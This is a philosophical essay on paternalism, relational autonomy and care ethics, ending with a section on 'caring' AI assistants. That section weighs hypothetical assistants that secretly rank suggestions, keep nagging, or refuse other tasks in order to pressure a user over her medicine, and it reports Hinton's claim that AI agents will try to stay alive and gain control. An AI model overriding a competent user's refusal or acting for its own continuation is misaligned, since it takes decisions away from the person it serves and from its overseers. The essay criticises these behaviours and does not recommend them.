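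### Maternalism, and a doctor who waits

Ana has told her doctor what she wants, but helpers often have to act before the other person has said what she wants. Some philosophers think a close relationship can then make up for the missing consent. In *Relational Autonomy, Paternalism, and Maternalism*, Specker Sullivan and Niker (2018) use the word *maternalism* for acting for another person's benefit without her explicit consent, but in a way that takes her agency into account. For example, a man whose wife is late for dinner might order for her because he knows what she likes. They don't mean that acting this way is especially feminine.

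They set two conditions for such an act to be justified. The relational condition is that the two people trust each other. The epistemic condition is that the helper knows the other person well enough to judge that the act will support her autonomy. A typical paternalist believes he can judge what is good for someone better than she can, whereas a maternalist believes he knows what she would choose.

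Hirsch tests the idea on an invented case in which Susan, an oncologist, has treated Brad for five years. New tests suggest that his cancer has returned. Susan knows that bad news makes Brad panic so much that he can't think clearly. She also knows that he has long been preparing for an exam for a new career, which he will take in three days. She says nothing about her suspicion and invites him to talk in a week.

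A doctor who has known Brad for half an hour might delay the news because she thinks nobody should hear such things without a partner present. She doesn't know whether he has a partner or would want one there. Most people would think her decision worse than Susan's, and maternalism explains why.

In Hirsch's other, more difficult comparison, Susan goes on holiday and a stand-in doctor reads all her notes. The stand-in learns about the panic and the exam, and also decides to wait. Hirsch thinks the stand-in still lacks the right kind of knowledge, because Susan's comes from years of contact with Brad, in which she has seen for herself how he behaves when he is nervous. Even if the stand-in had listened to a podcast Brad recorded throughout his illness, she would not have shared those experiences with him.

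Susan probably does understand Brad better than the stand-in does. But this is a matter of degree, and very good notes might make the stand-in just as likely to be right. It's then hard to see why only Susan may keep the news from him. Suppose instead that Brad had told Susan a year earlier, "If you find anything just before my exam, tell me afterwards", and she had written it down. The stand-in could follow that instruction as properly as Susan could, without ever having met him. This suggests that a doctor needs Brad's decision, and that knowing him well is often a poor substitute for it.

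Hirsch starts from a constitutive view, on which certain relationships are part of autonomy, and so she doesn't think Susan has trespassed on a private sphere that belongs to Brad alone. She proposes three criteria for judging whether a doctor may intervene like this:

- The relationship must give the doctor real access to the patient's goals, values and preferences. It should be continuous and fairly long, cover more than one sort of situation, and let the patient be himself without pretending.
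- The doctor must be trying to further the patient's goals and not her own.
- The doctor must treat the patient as an equal and intend to work with him on the decisions that follow.

Hirsch thinks that if Susan meets them, her silence could even express respect for Brad's authority, because passing the exam would give him confidence for the treatment ahead. But part of Susan's reasoning is that she would not want bad news before an exam. Noddings called this projection, and it is a risk even after five years. Hirsch also admits that Brad might have decided that morning to skip the exam and devote himself to his health, in which case Susan would have kept from him the news he most needed.

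Specker Sullivan and Niker concede that a helper may find out only afterwards whether she knew the other person well enough. They consider their conditions strict, and Hirsch likewise accepts that few doctors will ever meet her own. Hirsch still calls what Susan does paternalism, which needs a justification, and she puts more emphasis on making such decisions unnecessary. Susan could have asked Brad long before whether he always wanted to hear results at once.

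Maternalism doesn't justify the reminders from Ana's daughter, because it applies only to people who haven't said what they want, and Ana has. Brad hasn't, but only because Susan hasn't told him there is a decision to make. If helpers may act on wishes a person hasn't expressed, they can also keep that person from expressing inconvenient ones. Although Susan didn't override a refusal, Brad could complain that she never gave him the chance to refuse.

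### When the family is in the room

Relatives can help a patient think or do the thinking for her. In *Enabling People To Live Well* (2013), a report on care that takes patients' own aims seriously, the Health Foundation asks clinicians to notice how families support or constrain what a person can do. In practice, doctors have often been suspicious of heavy family involvement.

The bioethicist Anita Ho argued against this suspicion in 2008. Patients are also husbands, mothers and daughters, and a woman who considers what an operation would mean for her children may be acting on her own values. Ho thinks that unless there is abuse or neglect, clinicians should abide by a patient's stated wishes, even if she is deferring to her family. On this view, Ana's doctor should accept her decision in version (b), even though her husband's opinion settled it. The doctor may still see her once alone,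 since he can hardly rule out abuse if her husband is always present.

Pujol and colleagues discuss a harder case, from a 2024 paper by Foo and colleagues. A 63-year-old woman with terminal bone cancer sometimes asks her doctors to withdraw life-sustaining treatment so that she won't be a burden on her daughter, and at other times wants to live longer. She is fully competent, but she asks the doctors to speak to her daughter and let her daughter decide. The daughter wants every possible treatment. The mother has put her family first all her life.

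Foo and colleagues think the staff should help the mother work out what matters to her, given the life she has led, but should not try to make her value herself more. They argue that there isn't time for that at the end of someone's life, and that if autonomy required it, many dying patients wouldn't count as autonomous. Pujol and colleagues agree that valuing herself more can't be a condition for letting her decide, but they want the patient, relatives and staff to work out together what good care would be. This is attractive, but the two women want opposite things. If they never agree, the mother's own answer has to count for more, because she is the one who is dying.

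Pujol and colleagues' main example, a composite of several real patients, shows how easily a family's wishes can replace a patient's own. Mrs Mia is 75 and has advanced cancer. Morphine relieves her pain but makes her confused, and her son, who has moved into her hospital room, asks the weekend doctor to stop the continuous dose. As a compromise, the doctor stops it but keeps the extra doses for when the pain is bad. Her mind clears, but her pain gets worse. She never contradicts her son, and she also agrees to whatever the doctors suggest.

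One nurse gets on well with the son, and he lets her be alone with his mother. Sometimes, when she gives Mrs Mia a dose of morphine, they exchange a smile and agree not to tell him. Pujol and colleagues conclude mainly that the staff needed to build trust with the son, who was frightened and felt guilty, and to keep everyone talking. That would have helped, but the smile also suggests that Mrs Mia had a preference about the morphine that she would not express in front of her son. A doctor could have asked her about it privately during one of her clearer hours, before agreeing on a compromise with the son.

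Clinics can also pressure patients to involve relatives when they don't want to. *The uneven triad*, a 2025 interview study in mental health care, reports that some patients wanted to manage alone or not to burden their relatives, and that some of them felt obliged to involve relatives. Several professionals said that patients should in theory choose who belongs to their support group, but that professionals often decide in practice, particularly in a crisis. A clinic that takes a relational view of autonomy should ask which relationships help the particular patient. The view gives no reason to assume that having more relatives attend will make her more autonomous.

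### Supported decision-making and Article 12

For people whose capacity to make decisions is in doubt, the law has traditionally appointed someone else to decide in their best interests. Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, instead recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires states to provide the support they need to use it.

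Pujol and colleagues describe supported decision-making as an arrangement that an adult freely enters with people she trusts, who help her understand the options, weigh them and communicate a choice. A supporter might remind a man with dementia how he has always felt about hospitals, or notice that he grips the chair whenever someone mentions one. Support can also include treating his pain first so that he can concentrate.

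Article 12 says that safeguards must respect a person's "rights, will and preferences". In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the Convention went further, saying that if serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, others must act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences instead of on judgments about her best interests. The surrogate for Carl, Groll's confused patient, weighs his refusal of the feeding tube against his other interests. On the committee's approach, supporters would first try to find out what he is afraid of and whether he understands the tube. If they still couldn't tell what he wanted, they would ask what he would want rather than what would be good for him.

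The committee also wants states to abolish systems in which one person decides for another against her will. Critics doubt that this can work in every case. A woman with bipolar disorder might, while well, beg her brother to stop her from giving away her savings the next time she becomes manic, and then be furious with him when he tries. The psychiatrist George Szmukler suggests using "will" for a person's settled commitments and "preferences" for what she wants at the moment, and generally letting her will prevail if they conflict. By stopping her, the brother would then be carrying out her will. Defenders of the committee's position reply that people have overridden disabled adults for generations in the name of their best interests, and that exceptions tend to grow.

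Szmukler's distinction works well for the woman with bipolar disorder because she gave an explicit instruction. Without one, someone else has to interpret her will, and that person has much of the power once held by whoever judged her best interests. Ana's daughter could also use the distinction, by saying that her mother's settled will is to stay independent and that her wish to stop the drug is a passing preference. Pujol and colleagues warn that supporters have their own beliefs and interests and can influence someone without meaning to. They also expect supporters to protect people from serious harm, which brings back some of the conflict that support was meant to remove.

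### What the studies measure

The largest body of evidence concerns decision aids, such as leaflets, videos and programs that set out the options and ask people what matters to them. The 2024 update of the Cochrane review of these aids covers 209 trials with more than 100,000 participants. People who used an aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge of their options than people who received usual care. They were also more likely to make an informed choice that matched their values and less likely to leave the decision to someone else.

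These results are relevant to respect, because a person can hardly exercise authority over a decision she doesn't understand. Checking patients' choices against their values might even detect version (b), if Ana said that avoiding a stroke mattered most to her and then stopped the drug. But a clinic could do well on all these measures and still keep pressing the few patients who refuse what their doctors recommend. To find out whether it respects them, researchers would have to follow those patients and record whether the staff accepted the refusal, how often they raised it again, and whether the patients' later care got worse.

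Trials of supported decision-making are much rarer, and most other studies collect opinions or describe what happens. When Elwyn and colleagues revised the three-talk model, 59 per cent of the 316 doctors they surveyed agreed that it could be helpful in practice, but only 7 of the 153 people who completed an earlier survey gave their role as "patient". For *Relational autonomy in breast diseases care* (2018), Shih, Rapport and colleagues studied ten women and eight clinicians at one private hospital in Australia, which is enough to describe how relationships affect treatment choices but not to compare ways of helping. A 2019 review by Gómez-Vírseda and colleagues, which Pujol and colleagues build on, covers 50 works of ethical argument about relational autonomy at the end of life. It can show what ethicists mean by the term, but not whether patients are better off when doctors adopt the idea.

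A recent study of a feeding robot shows that feeling autonomous can differ greatly from having a say. Vallès-Peris, Barrué and Alenyà (2026) observed nine patients in a palliative care hospital in Barcelona, aged 52 to 86, who had severe difficulty moving their arms. Each ate a snack with the robot on five days, for a total of 45 meals. Three patients started each spoonful by pressing a button, three by looking at the robot, and three used a version that also spoke to them. The differences between the versions had no noticeable effect on the meals.

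In interviews, the patients were very positive about the robot's effect on their autonomy. Yet they couldn't choose what to eat with it. The first patients had to have fat-free yogurt because other desserts fell off the spoon, and one man who asked for custard didn't get it. The patients also had no say in how many people came to watch. Setting up the robot took about 20 minutes a day.

Vallès-Peris and colleagues attribute the good ratings to the robot's place in a network of care. An engineer and a nursing assistant came every day, grandchildren visited to see the machine, and other staff dropped in. One man of 83 said it was good that "they count on me to do things like this". The researchers acknowledge that people often respond well to the attention they get in a study, but think this attention is part of what needs explaining. They may be right that feeling useful and noticed strengthens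 the self-respect that autonomy depends on. But with nine patients and no comparison group, the study can't separate the robot's effect on the ratings from the effect of the company.

An 86-year-old woman said she didn't like the robot, but when the interviewer asked whether she wanted to go on eating with it, she answered, "Yes, with many people." She seems to have wanted the company more than the robot. The same visitors could have come without it, and somebody could have asked her which dessert she wanted.

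## 2019 to 2026: whether help must be accepted to count as care

The woman in Barcelona who disliked the feeding robot still agreed to keep eating with it. Some care ethicists think help becomes care only when the person accepts it, so they would say her agreement helps determine whether anyone cared for her at all. If they are right, nobody can care for someone against her will, and the Kantian charge does not apply to any act of care.

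### Recognising care and accepting help

In *Caring*, Noddings says that two people have a caring relation if and only if one of them cares for the other and the other recognises that she does. A carer who gets no recognition has not necessarily been negligent. The other person may be paranoid, for instance, so that nothing she does can reach him. In a later book, Noddings says that caring without this recognition is "only partly actualized".

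Noddings's reasons are largely about carers. In a passage that Bennett quotes, she describes how exhausted mothers become when their babies can't respond normally, and says that teachers with unresponsive pupils suffer in the same way. A response also lets a carer check how she is doing. It needn't be thanks. Noddings also accepts a pupil's growing enthusiasm for a project, or just a glow of well-being.

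These are good reasons to hope for a response, and they explain why care is hard to keep up without one, but not why it would stop being care. Noddings's condition doesn't protect Ana either, because recognising that someone cares is different from accepting what they do. Ana knows that her daughter sends the messages about the pill out of love, and she could say so while asking her to stop.

### Kittay's completed care

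Eva Feder Kittay, who asks for more than recognition, wanted an account of care that both disabled people and those who look after them could accept. In *The ethics of care*, Kittay (2011) grants that care can be an oppressive intrusion, since helpers have power over intimate parts of a disabled person's life. She also grants that people feel having to beg for care is an affront to their dignity. But she points out that some disabled people can exercise important capabilities only if they can depend on others for care. Her daughter Sesha, who can't talk, needs help with almost everything.

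In *Learning from My Daughter* (2019), Kittay distinguishes care in the everyday sense from care as it ought to be, which she writes as "CARE". In *Different approach to medical decision-making in difficult circumstances* (2021), Butchart, Krumenacker and Baig find three criteria for CARE: the carer acts out of concern for the person, the person actively takes up the help, and the help benefits her. The carer should serve her "genuine needs" and "legitimate wants", and try to see these from her point of view. A want isn't legitimate if satisfying it would harm others or ask too much of the carer.

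Ana's wish for the reminders to stop is legitimate by this standard, since it harms nobody else and asks her daughter only to do less. But avoiding a stroke is plausibly a genuine need. Her daughter could appeal to either the wish or the need, so only the requirement that Ana take up the help for it to count as care can protect her.

Kittay defends that requirement with a distinction from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Some verbs, like "search" and "treat", describe a task, while others, like "find" and "cure", describe an achievement. Someone whose keys are still missing hasn't found them. Kittay thinks "care", in the full sense, is an achievement verb. She imagines someone who waters a plant from a glass of clear liquid that turns out to be vinegar. The plant dies, and Kittay says this person meant to care for it but didn't. We may praise people who fail in this way for their good hearts,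 but not as carers.

Kittay talks about "taking up" care because "receiving" it sounds passive. As Wilson puts it in *Review of Eva Feder Kittay, Learning from My Daughter*, the person helped has an active part in the process. This is easy to understand when that person can speak. In a 2016 interview with Marieke Potma, *The completion of care as taking up of another’s actions as care*, Kittay explained how the idea applies to people who can't.

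An unconscious man can't endorse anything, but Kittay says his body can take up care and carers can treat it with dignity. Turning him every few hours to prevent bedsores would presumably be an example. With someone who is conscious but doesn't speak, the carer has to look for signs. Sesha's carer Peggy was once trying to get her to do exercises a therapist had recommended, but Sesha paid no attention. Peggy eventually followed Sesha's gaze and saw that she was watching a leaf fall. Kittay took the motto "Not my way, your way, Sesha" from this episode.

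When there are no clear signs of whether the person accepts the help, Kittay allows the carer to rely on acknowledgement that may come later, as parents do, or to ask whether the person would endorse the help if she could understand it. The carer must keep checking, and may still get it wrong.

This is an advance for people like Sesha, because the Kantian charge protects people who are competent to decide but does little for anyone else. On Kittay's account, a woman who has never spoken can still make a carer's plan fail by looking away from it. But such signs are difficult to read. In *'Why Bother?'*, van der Weele (2025) reports fieldwork among carers of people with profound intellectual disabilities, and finds that doubt about what is in the other person's mind always threatens their work. The carers counter this doubt by imagining the people they look after as participants in ordinary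 human life. This probably makes them kinder, but carers who need to see people this way to keep going may also be too ready to believe that their care has been accepted.

### The argument from uptake

Kittay wants to distinguish care from what she calls maternalism. By this she means acting as though one already knows what is good for someone, which is nearly the opposite of what Specker Sullivan and Niker mean by the word. Her account suggests a short argument:

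1. Help is care only if the person helped takes it up as care.
2. A person on whom someone imposes help doesn't take it up as care.
3. So imposed help isn't care.
4. So care is never paternalistic.

Carers can apply Kittay's standard before they act, so it isn't just a way of disowning them after they have gone too far. Ana has already said no, so her daughter has good reason to expect, before sending any reminders, that they will fail by this standard.

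But the second step is false if acceptance may come later. People sometimes come to appreciate help they resisted at the time, and a daughter who is confident that her mother will eventually be grateful could continue the reminders, hoping they will turn out to have been care all along. Accepted help can also be paternalistic. In Groll's example, a man's friend secretly pays off his debts. He might be delighted when he finds out, even though she never asked him.

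Even if the argument worked, it would show only that the daughter isn't caring for Ana, not why her behavior is wrong. The completion requirement puts her in the same category as Kittay's person with the vinegar, who also failed to care but was unlucky and wronged nobody. The Kantian charge explains why the daughter does wrong Ana if she ignores a clear refusal.

### Is the requirement too demanding?

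Mintz and Wasserman (2020), in *Caring for People with Disabilities*, admire Kittay's book but think it demands too much of carers and of the people they help. They object in particular to her expectation that disabled people include their carers as participants in all their dealings with others. Suppose a man pays an assistant to cut up his food at dinner with an old friend. He should treat the assistant politely and pay her properly, but requiring him to bring her into the conversation as well seems excessive.

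Kittay replied that care requires respect, but respect doesn't require care. The second claim helps with the man at dinner, because he and his assistant can respect each other without the relationship Kittay describes. The first matters more for Ana. If care requires respect, and respect forbids overriding a competent refusal, then Ana's daughter isn't caring for her when she overrides her refusal. Unlike the argument from uptake, this argument doesn't depend on whether Ana is grateful next year. It also explains why the daughter has done something wrong, but only because it borrows the Kantian principle about respect. A Kantian could accept the argument and give up only the everyday use of "care", on which people often care for each other disrespectfully.

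### Bennett's degrees of care

Bennett agrees with Kittay and Noddings that acceptance is important, but thinks they are wrong to make it a necessary condition of care. He disputes Kittay's comparison of caring with curing. Doctors can cure pneumonia in a patient who is in a coma without his ever knowing. Treatment is also meant to become unnecessary, whereas caring for someone has no natural end point. And unlike a plant given vinegar, a person may gain something from good intentions. Kittay herself says that someone who sees that her carer's efforts will fail can still benefit from knowing that he wanted to help.

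Kittay could answer that the coma patient's body took up the treatment. But his body only got better, and if that counts as "uptake", then in his case uptake adds nothing to the separate requirement that care should benefit the person. Extending this meaning to someone who is awake would be dangerous, because Ana's body would take up the anticoagulant whether or not she accepted it.

Bennett also discusses an example from the philosopher Stephanie Collins. Two people each find an injured dog and drive it to a vet. One arrives in time, but the other gets stuck in traffic and arrives five minutes too late. It seems strange to say that only the first driver cared for a dog. Bennett prefers to say that care comes in degrees, with a threshold for counting as care at all, then good care, and finally "optimal" care, which is the best anyone could do in the circumstances.

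This is closer to how people talk about their families. Most of us would say that Ana's daughter is caring for her mother, but badly. It also means that care can be paternalistic, so a care ethicist who follows Bennett has to explain what is bad about paternalistic care. Bennett defers the question of how to assess degrees of care. If a refusal only lowers the quality of care, a large enough benefit might raise it again, and Ana would once more have a helper who weighs her refusal against the risk of a stroke.

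### Engster's objective standard

Engster (2026), in *Does Care Need Completing?*, attacks Kittay's answer to paternalism most directly. He takes completion to mean that the person receiving care endorses, explicitly or implicitly, the benefits a carer provides. He argues that completion neither reliably separates good care from bad nor effectively protects people against paternalistic abuse.

Cases that support him are easy to imagine. A confused man may curse the nurse who cleans his infected leg, and never understand why she did it. A woman in a nursing home may thank the staff warmly for leaving her in bed all day, because she has forgotten that anything better was possible. The test of endorsement implies that the nurse has failed and the nursing home has done well. Kittay could say that the man would endorse the cleaning if he understood it, and that the woman would object if she remembered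 how her days used to be. These judgments are sensible, but they rely on someone else's view of what is good for the man and the woman.

Abuse is a harder problem, because the carer is often the only person present to interpret the response, and a carer who abuses someone who can't speak may report that she seemed content. Wilson thinks that life for people with cognitive disabilities is grimmer than Kittay's book suggests, and mentions sexual abuse in institutions and group homes. In *Disability, dependency, and care*, an episode of the podcast Careful Thinking, Kittay repeats that care needs completing, but also worries about how to support people without letting the supporters dominate them.

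Engster proposes an objective standard based on Darwall's theory of rational care, with attentiveness, responsiveness and respect added. An inspector could then ask what someone who cared about the woman in the nursing home should want for her, as well as whether she is satisfied. That is a clear improvement in her case. Whether it is an improvement in Ana's case depends on how the amended standard treats respect. If respect is a limit, the daughter must stop the reminders at any level of risk, and Engster has put the Kantian principle into his account of good care. If it is one consideration among several, a serious enough danger could outweigh it. The modest kind of respect in Engster's earlier theory wouldn't rule out the reminders, because Ana's daughter could presume that her mother understands her own needs and still send the message every morning.

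Darwall kept a person's authority separate from what is good for her, so his theory of welfare alone can't supply the limit.

### Four ways Ana might accept

People accept help at different times and for different reasons, and Kittay's requirement looks stronger in some cases than in others. Suppose the help in each case is the reminders.

**Acceptance beforehand.** When Ana first got her prescription, she told her daughter to remind her every morning, and to continue if Ana became nervous about bleeding. While that instruction stands, the reminders aren't paternalistic, even on days when they annoy her, because Ana has the authority to decide and she asked for them. The same authority lets her withdraw the instruction, and in version (a), where she has thought the matter through, she has. Her daughter may ask whether she remembers the arrangement, but may not hold her to it. The instruction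 would have more force if Ana had given it because she expected to lose her judgment, like the woman with bipolar disorder who asked her brother to protect her savings.

Suppose Ana accepts the help only later. Her daughter ignores her refusal, Ana gives in and takes the drug, and a year later she thanks her daughter. Kittay says of parents who expect such thanks, "If they don't thank you later, maybe what you did wasn't care." But it is hard to know what Ana's thanks would prove. If a hundred daughters did the same, only a few of their mothers would avoid a stroke because of it, and nobody could tell which. Mothers who had a stroke anyway, or bled badly, would probably be less grateful, although their daughters had done the same thing on the same evidence. Kittay accepts that whether care succeeds depends partly on luck. But whether Ana's daughter had the right to go on was settled on the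 first morning, before luck had played any part.

Ana could also be glad that she took the drug and still think that her daughter had no business nagging her. She would be endorsing the benefit, which is what completion requires on Engster's reading, without endorsing the nagging. Even forgiving her daughter would mean treating the nagging as a wrong. Later thanks are a better justification for a parent who took a screaming child to the dentist, because the child didn't yet have the authority that Ana has.

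The daughter might not want to wait a year. She could claim that Ana would accept the reminders now if she saw things clearly, since Ana values her independence and a stroke could end it. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe (2023) distinguishes two kinds of paternalist. An internal paternalist judges someone mistaken by a standard within that person's own point of view, which may include her "ideal" self, while an external paternalist uses a standard from outside it. Kittay meant the appeal to what someone would endorse to apply to people who can't understand their situation. Applied to Ana, who understands hers, it makes the paternalism internal but doesn't remove it.

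The daughter may be wrong that Ana is failing to govern herself. *Caring, minimal autonomy, and the limits of liberalism* discusses a patient named Lazaroff, whose choice contradicted the values he professed. The surgeon Atul Gawande thought Lazaroff had chosen badly, and suggested that doctors may sometimes intervene in such cases. The chapter argues that people can choose against their own values and still exercise their autonomy.

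**Acceptance from habit or fear.** In version (c), where Ana has stopped weighing such things, the assistant suggests bringing back the reminders and she taps "yes", or she lets her daughter go on with them because she needs her daughter to drive her to the timber yard. Neither response answers the charge. The tap shows only that she didn't object, and in the second case she goes along with the reminders so that she doesn't lose her lifts. Habit isn't always a bad sign, though. If Ana taps "yes" to another order of the sandpaper she chose years ago, she is relying on a decision she made and could easily change.

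Kittay would presumably say that complying out of fear doesn't count as taking up care. That seems right, but someone then has to decide whether Ana's "yes" is genuine. A daughter who doubts only her mother's refusals will have little desire to do so. Butchart and colleagues, who apply Kittay's ideas to the rationing of ventilators in a pandemic, say that if a patient doesn't want the scarce treatment, it is caring to give him what he does want. They are right, but a hospital short of ventilators has little reason to ask whether he is refusing out of fear.

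Some acceptance that a helper produces is perfectly good. If Ana's doctor finds a clearer way to explain the risks and she changes her mind, he has caused her to accept the reminders, but she has made the decision. If her daughter instead describes a friend's stroke at supper every night until Ana can't bear it any more, Ana's acceptance shows only that the pressure worked, and doesn't justify it. Christman's point about the aid worker applies here too, because how a helper behaves can affect whether the other person is autonomous at all.

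Arranging someone's options lies between explaining a choice to her and wearing her down. *Care and choice architecture* studies how relatives help adults with intellectual disabilities make everyday decisions. It combines Kittay's ethics with Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's work on how the presentation of options influences choices. These adults often need a relative to present choices in a way that suits them. A sister whose brother panics in front of a full wardrobe might lay out two shirts that she knows he likes. This narrows his options, but without her help he might not get to choose at all.

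Ana doesn't need anyone to narrow hers. If her daughter arranges breakfast so that taking the pill is easier than thinking about it, she is doing something for Ana that Ana can do, and has done, herself. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the helper would be willing to tell Ana exactly how she got Ana to agree. The doctor could do this without embarrassment, but a daughter who had put the pill beside the coffee would have to admit she hoped Ana wouldn't think about it.

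## 2024 to 2026: does the charge hold against caring assistants?

Ana's AI assistant arranges the options on her screen all day, much as her daughter might at breakfast, and Ana is most likely to tap whatever is at the top. Since 2024, philosophers and AI researchers have asked how such a system should treat its user. Some start from care and others from respect, and most leave open what should happen when the two conflict.

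### What caring can mean for an assistant

In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) describe an assistant as a system that uses ordinary language and plans and carries out actions for its user over time, in line with her expectations. They think it can simulate caring but can't truly care, if caring includes a feeling of concern. It could still carry out the practice of meeting her needs.

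A "caring" assistant is one designed to serve the user's long-term good as well as her latest request. It would remember what she has told it, raise concerns, and sometimes decline a request or steer her towards something else. The table shows how Ana's assistant might do each of these.

| Behaviour | Leaves the decision with Ana | Acts for her good against her will |
|---|---|---|
| Serving her long-term good | It asks what she wants from the next ten years, and uses her answer when she asks for advice | It ranks its suggestions by their effect on her stroke risk without telling her |
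| Remembering | It reminds her of the date on which she said she would think again | It keeps mentioning a neighbour's stroke because that once made her hesitate |
| Raising concerns | When she first talks of stopping the drug, it gives her both risks | It adds a sentence about strokes to her calendar every morning |
| Declining or redirecting | It won't write to her doctor that she is still taking the drug | It won't order chisels until she has taken a pill |

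Both examples in the last row are refusals. Kant allowed a helper to refuse someone things the helper thought would do no good, as long as the person had no right to them. Ana has no right to help with misleading her doctor. But an assistant that refuses to order the chisels is using her workshop to pressure her over a decision about her medicine. The more of her life the assistant handles, the more pressure it can apply in this way.

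### From benefit to respect

Manzini and colleagues judge users' relationships with assistants by four values they find in good human relationships. *Benefit* covers particular, mostly short-term effects on the user, while *flourishing* covers her growth over a longer period. *Autonomy* means she acts on her own motives. *Care* is a commitment to meeting her needs, and they ask this mainly of the companies that make assistants. They worry about "frictionless" relationships, in which an assistant agrees with everything and its user never has to question herself.

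They also ask, but leave open, whether an assistant should follow the preferences its makers can infer from a user's behaviour or serve her longer-term interests, which would sometimes mean challenging her. Ana's request doesn't fit either option well. She has given an instruction, so nobody needs to infer what she prefers, and in version (a), where she has thought the matter through, she has already weighed her long-term interests. The paper recommends assistants that benefit people when they ask for it and in the way they expect, and it warns against paternalism. But it doesn't rank the four values, so a designer who cared most about flourishing could still keep the reminders going.

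In *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?*, Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery (2024) put respect first. They point out that AI developers often aim for helpful, honest and harmless systems, but a message can look harmless and still insult someone, as when a device congratulates its user on taking no steps that day. They think an assistant should wait until the user asks for extra help, do nothing on her behalf without permission, and let her negotiate how it treats her. They also think it should express uncertainty about her rather than draw conclusions from her past behaviour. An assistant that followed these duties would stop Ana's reminders in all three versions.

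The duties are more secure than the reason Alberts and colleagues give for them. They consider human dignity too contentious a basis, and rely on psychological evidence that people do worse when others undermine their sense of autonomy, competence or connection. In Darwall's terms, they treat autonomy as a benefit. If a study found that heart patients were happier and healthier with an assistant that nagged them politely, it would weaken the case for leaving such patients alone. They could answer that the existing evidence covers people of all ages and cultures, but Ana's standing to say "stop" shouldn't depend on what usually makes people thrive.

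They also describe an earlier proposal for smart devices by Van Kleek and colleagues, which lists four kinds of respect, including directive respect and care respect. A device shows directive respect by following its user's settings, and care respect by supporting her wellbeing if she allows it. That condition suits the Kantian because it makes Ana's permission a requirement for care rather than one more thing for the carer to weigh.

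### What an assistant owes in a given role

Reinecke, Earp and three colleagues think an assistant's duties depend on the role it plays, an idea they set out in *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (2025). They start from studies of what people expect of one another. Americans in one sample expected siblings to look after each other without keeping track of who owes what or giving orders. They judged ignoring someone's emotional needs to be worse in a friendship than at work, and refusing a reasonable order to be worse at work. The researchers propose surveys to find out whether people have the same expectations of AI. They see two reasons why people might not: an AI system, they assume, has no needs of its own, and its developer is always a third party to the relationship. An article on the technology site Stuff applies the idea to an AI tutor,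 health care provider and love interest, each of which should behave differently.

If Ana's assistant is a secretary, it should treat "stop reminding me" as an order. A nurse might properly ask one more question first, and a friend might say that she was worried. But Ana's assistant has something of all three roles, and Manzini and colleagues expect general-purpose assistants to blur roles in this way. If the role determines how hard an assistant may push back, a company could justify more pushback by describing its product as a health companion.

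Still, a nurse must also accept a competent patient's refusal. An assistant's role affects how much it may say before Ana decides, but not whether the decision is hers.

### AI as a mother, and AI as a local steward

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has proposed a very different role for AI, that of a mother. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that AI agents would soon try to stay alive and gain more control. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports that Hinton therefore wants companies to give them "maternal instincts". His model is "a mother being controlled by her baby", the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. According to Egan, in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, Hinton doubts that people can stay dominant over machines much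 smarter than them. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reports a talk in which he urged technology leaders to stop treating such machines as executive assistants.

Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher, told CNN that this was "the wrong way to frame it" (interview reproduced in Fanatical Futurist, 2025). She wants AI that preserves people's dignity and agency (reported by zhangxinyue, 2025, for the news site TMTPost).

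Hinton wants to prevent human extinction, and most people would accept a lot of nagging for that. But a baby controls its mother only in that it can make her come, and she then decides whether it needs milk or medicine. Hoagland objected to Noddings's use of mothers and infants as a model for much the same reason, and Kant made young children an exception to his rule about happiness.

Hinton could reply that good mothers let their children make more of their own decisions as they grow up. In Darwall's broccoli example, the parents of a middle-aged daughter should defer to her. But parents don't learn to do this just from wanting to protect a baby. Children also catch up with their parents, whereas people might never catch up with the machines Hinton has in mind. Such a machine would have to respect people even if they always knew less than it did. Hinton's proposal can't explain why it should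 without Li's concern with dignity.

Audrey Tang, a former digital minister of Taiwan, and Caroline Green, an ethicist at Oxford, start instead from Tronto's phases of care. Their "6-Pack of Care" is a set of principles for designing and governing AI. The University of Oxford's podcast episode *6-Pack of Care* lists them as attentiveness, responsibility, competence, responsiveness, solidarity and symbiosis. Tronto paired the first four with her phases of care. *Civic AI*, from the Institute for Ethics in AI, describes symbiosis as AI that belongs to a community and serves it, with some sense of when it has done enough.

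Green and Tang both want the people affected by an AI system to say what they need. In *Attentiveness in Long-Term Care AI*, Green (2026) describes a care worker who spends the last hour of a twelve-hour night shift on paperwork that a new AI transcription tool was supposed to handle. Nobody had asked her or the residents what would help. Tang (2026) describes citizens who deliberated about scam advertisements that impersonate people. Eighty-five per cent of the citizens endorsed the main recommendations, and the rest said they could live with them. Tang reports that such advertisements fell by 94 per cent within a year. The Living Library's *Civic AI* summarises the broader plan as building many small systems that a community can own, inspect, correct and switch off.

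This is a good way to settle rules for advertisements, because everyone has to live under the same ones, but it doesn't suit the reminders about Ana's pills. If her family or neighbours owned the assistant and 85 per cent of them voted to keep the reminders, they would have no more right to keep them on than her daughter has alone. Community control could protect Ana from a distant company, but she would also need to be able to turn the reminders off herself.

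### Can an assistant attend to Ana?

For Noddings, a carer takes in another person's view of things and then feels moved to act for that person. Kempt, Colombo and Nagel (2024), in *Human-Machine Relations and Relational Autonomy*, doubt that current machines can take in another person's view. A chatbot that seems to respond to Ana as an individual is matching what she types with patterns in its training data. Its advice is extrapolated from her preferences and other people's, not based on a judgment of her character. Noddings might compare this to projection, although the assistant would be projecting other users onto Ana rather than its own feelings.

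An assistant also has an advantage over Ana's daughter here, because it doesn't dread nursing Ana after a stroke and so can't mistake its own dread for Ana's. Noddings later recommended asking questions and thinking about the replies, which an assistant can at least imitate, at any hour and without getting tired.

The Kantian charge doesn't depend on whether the helper's attention is genuine. A clerk who understood nothing about the workshop could still follow Ana's instruction. An assistant's lack of real attention makes its advice worse, but the assistant can still respect a refusal.

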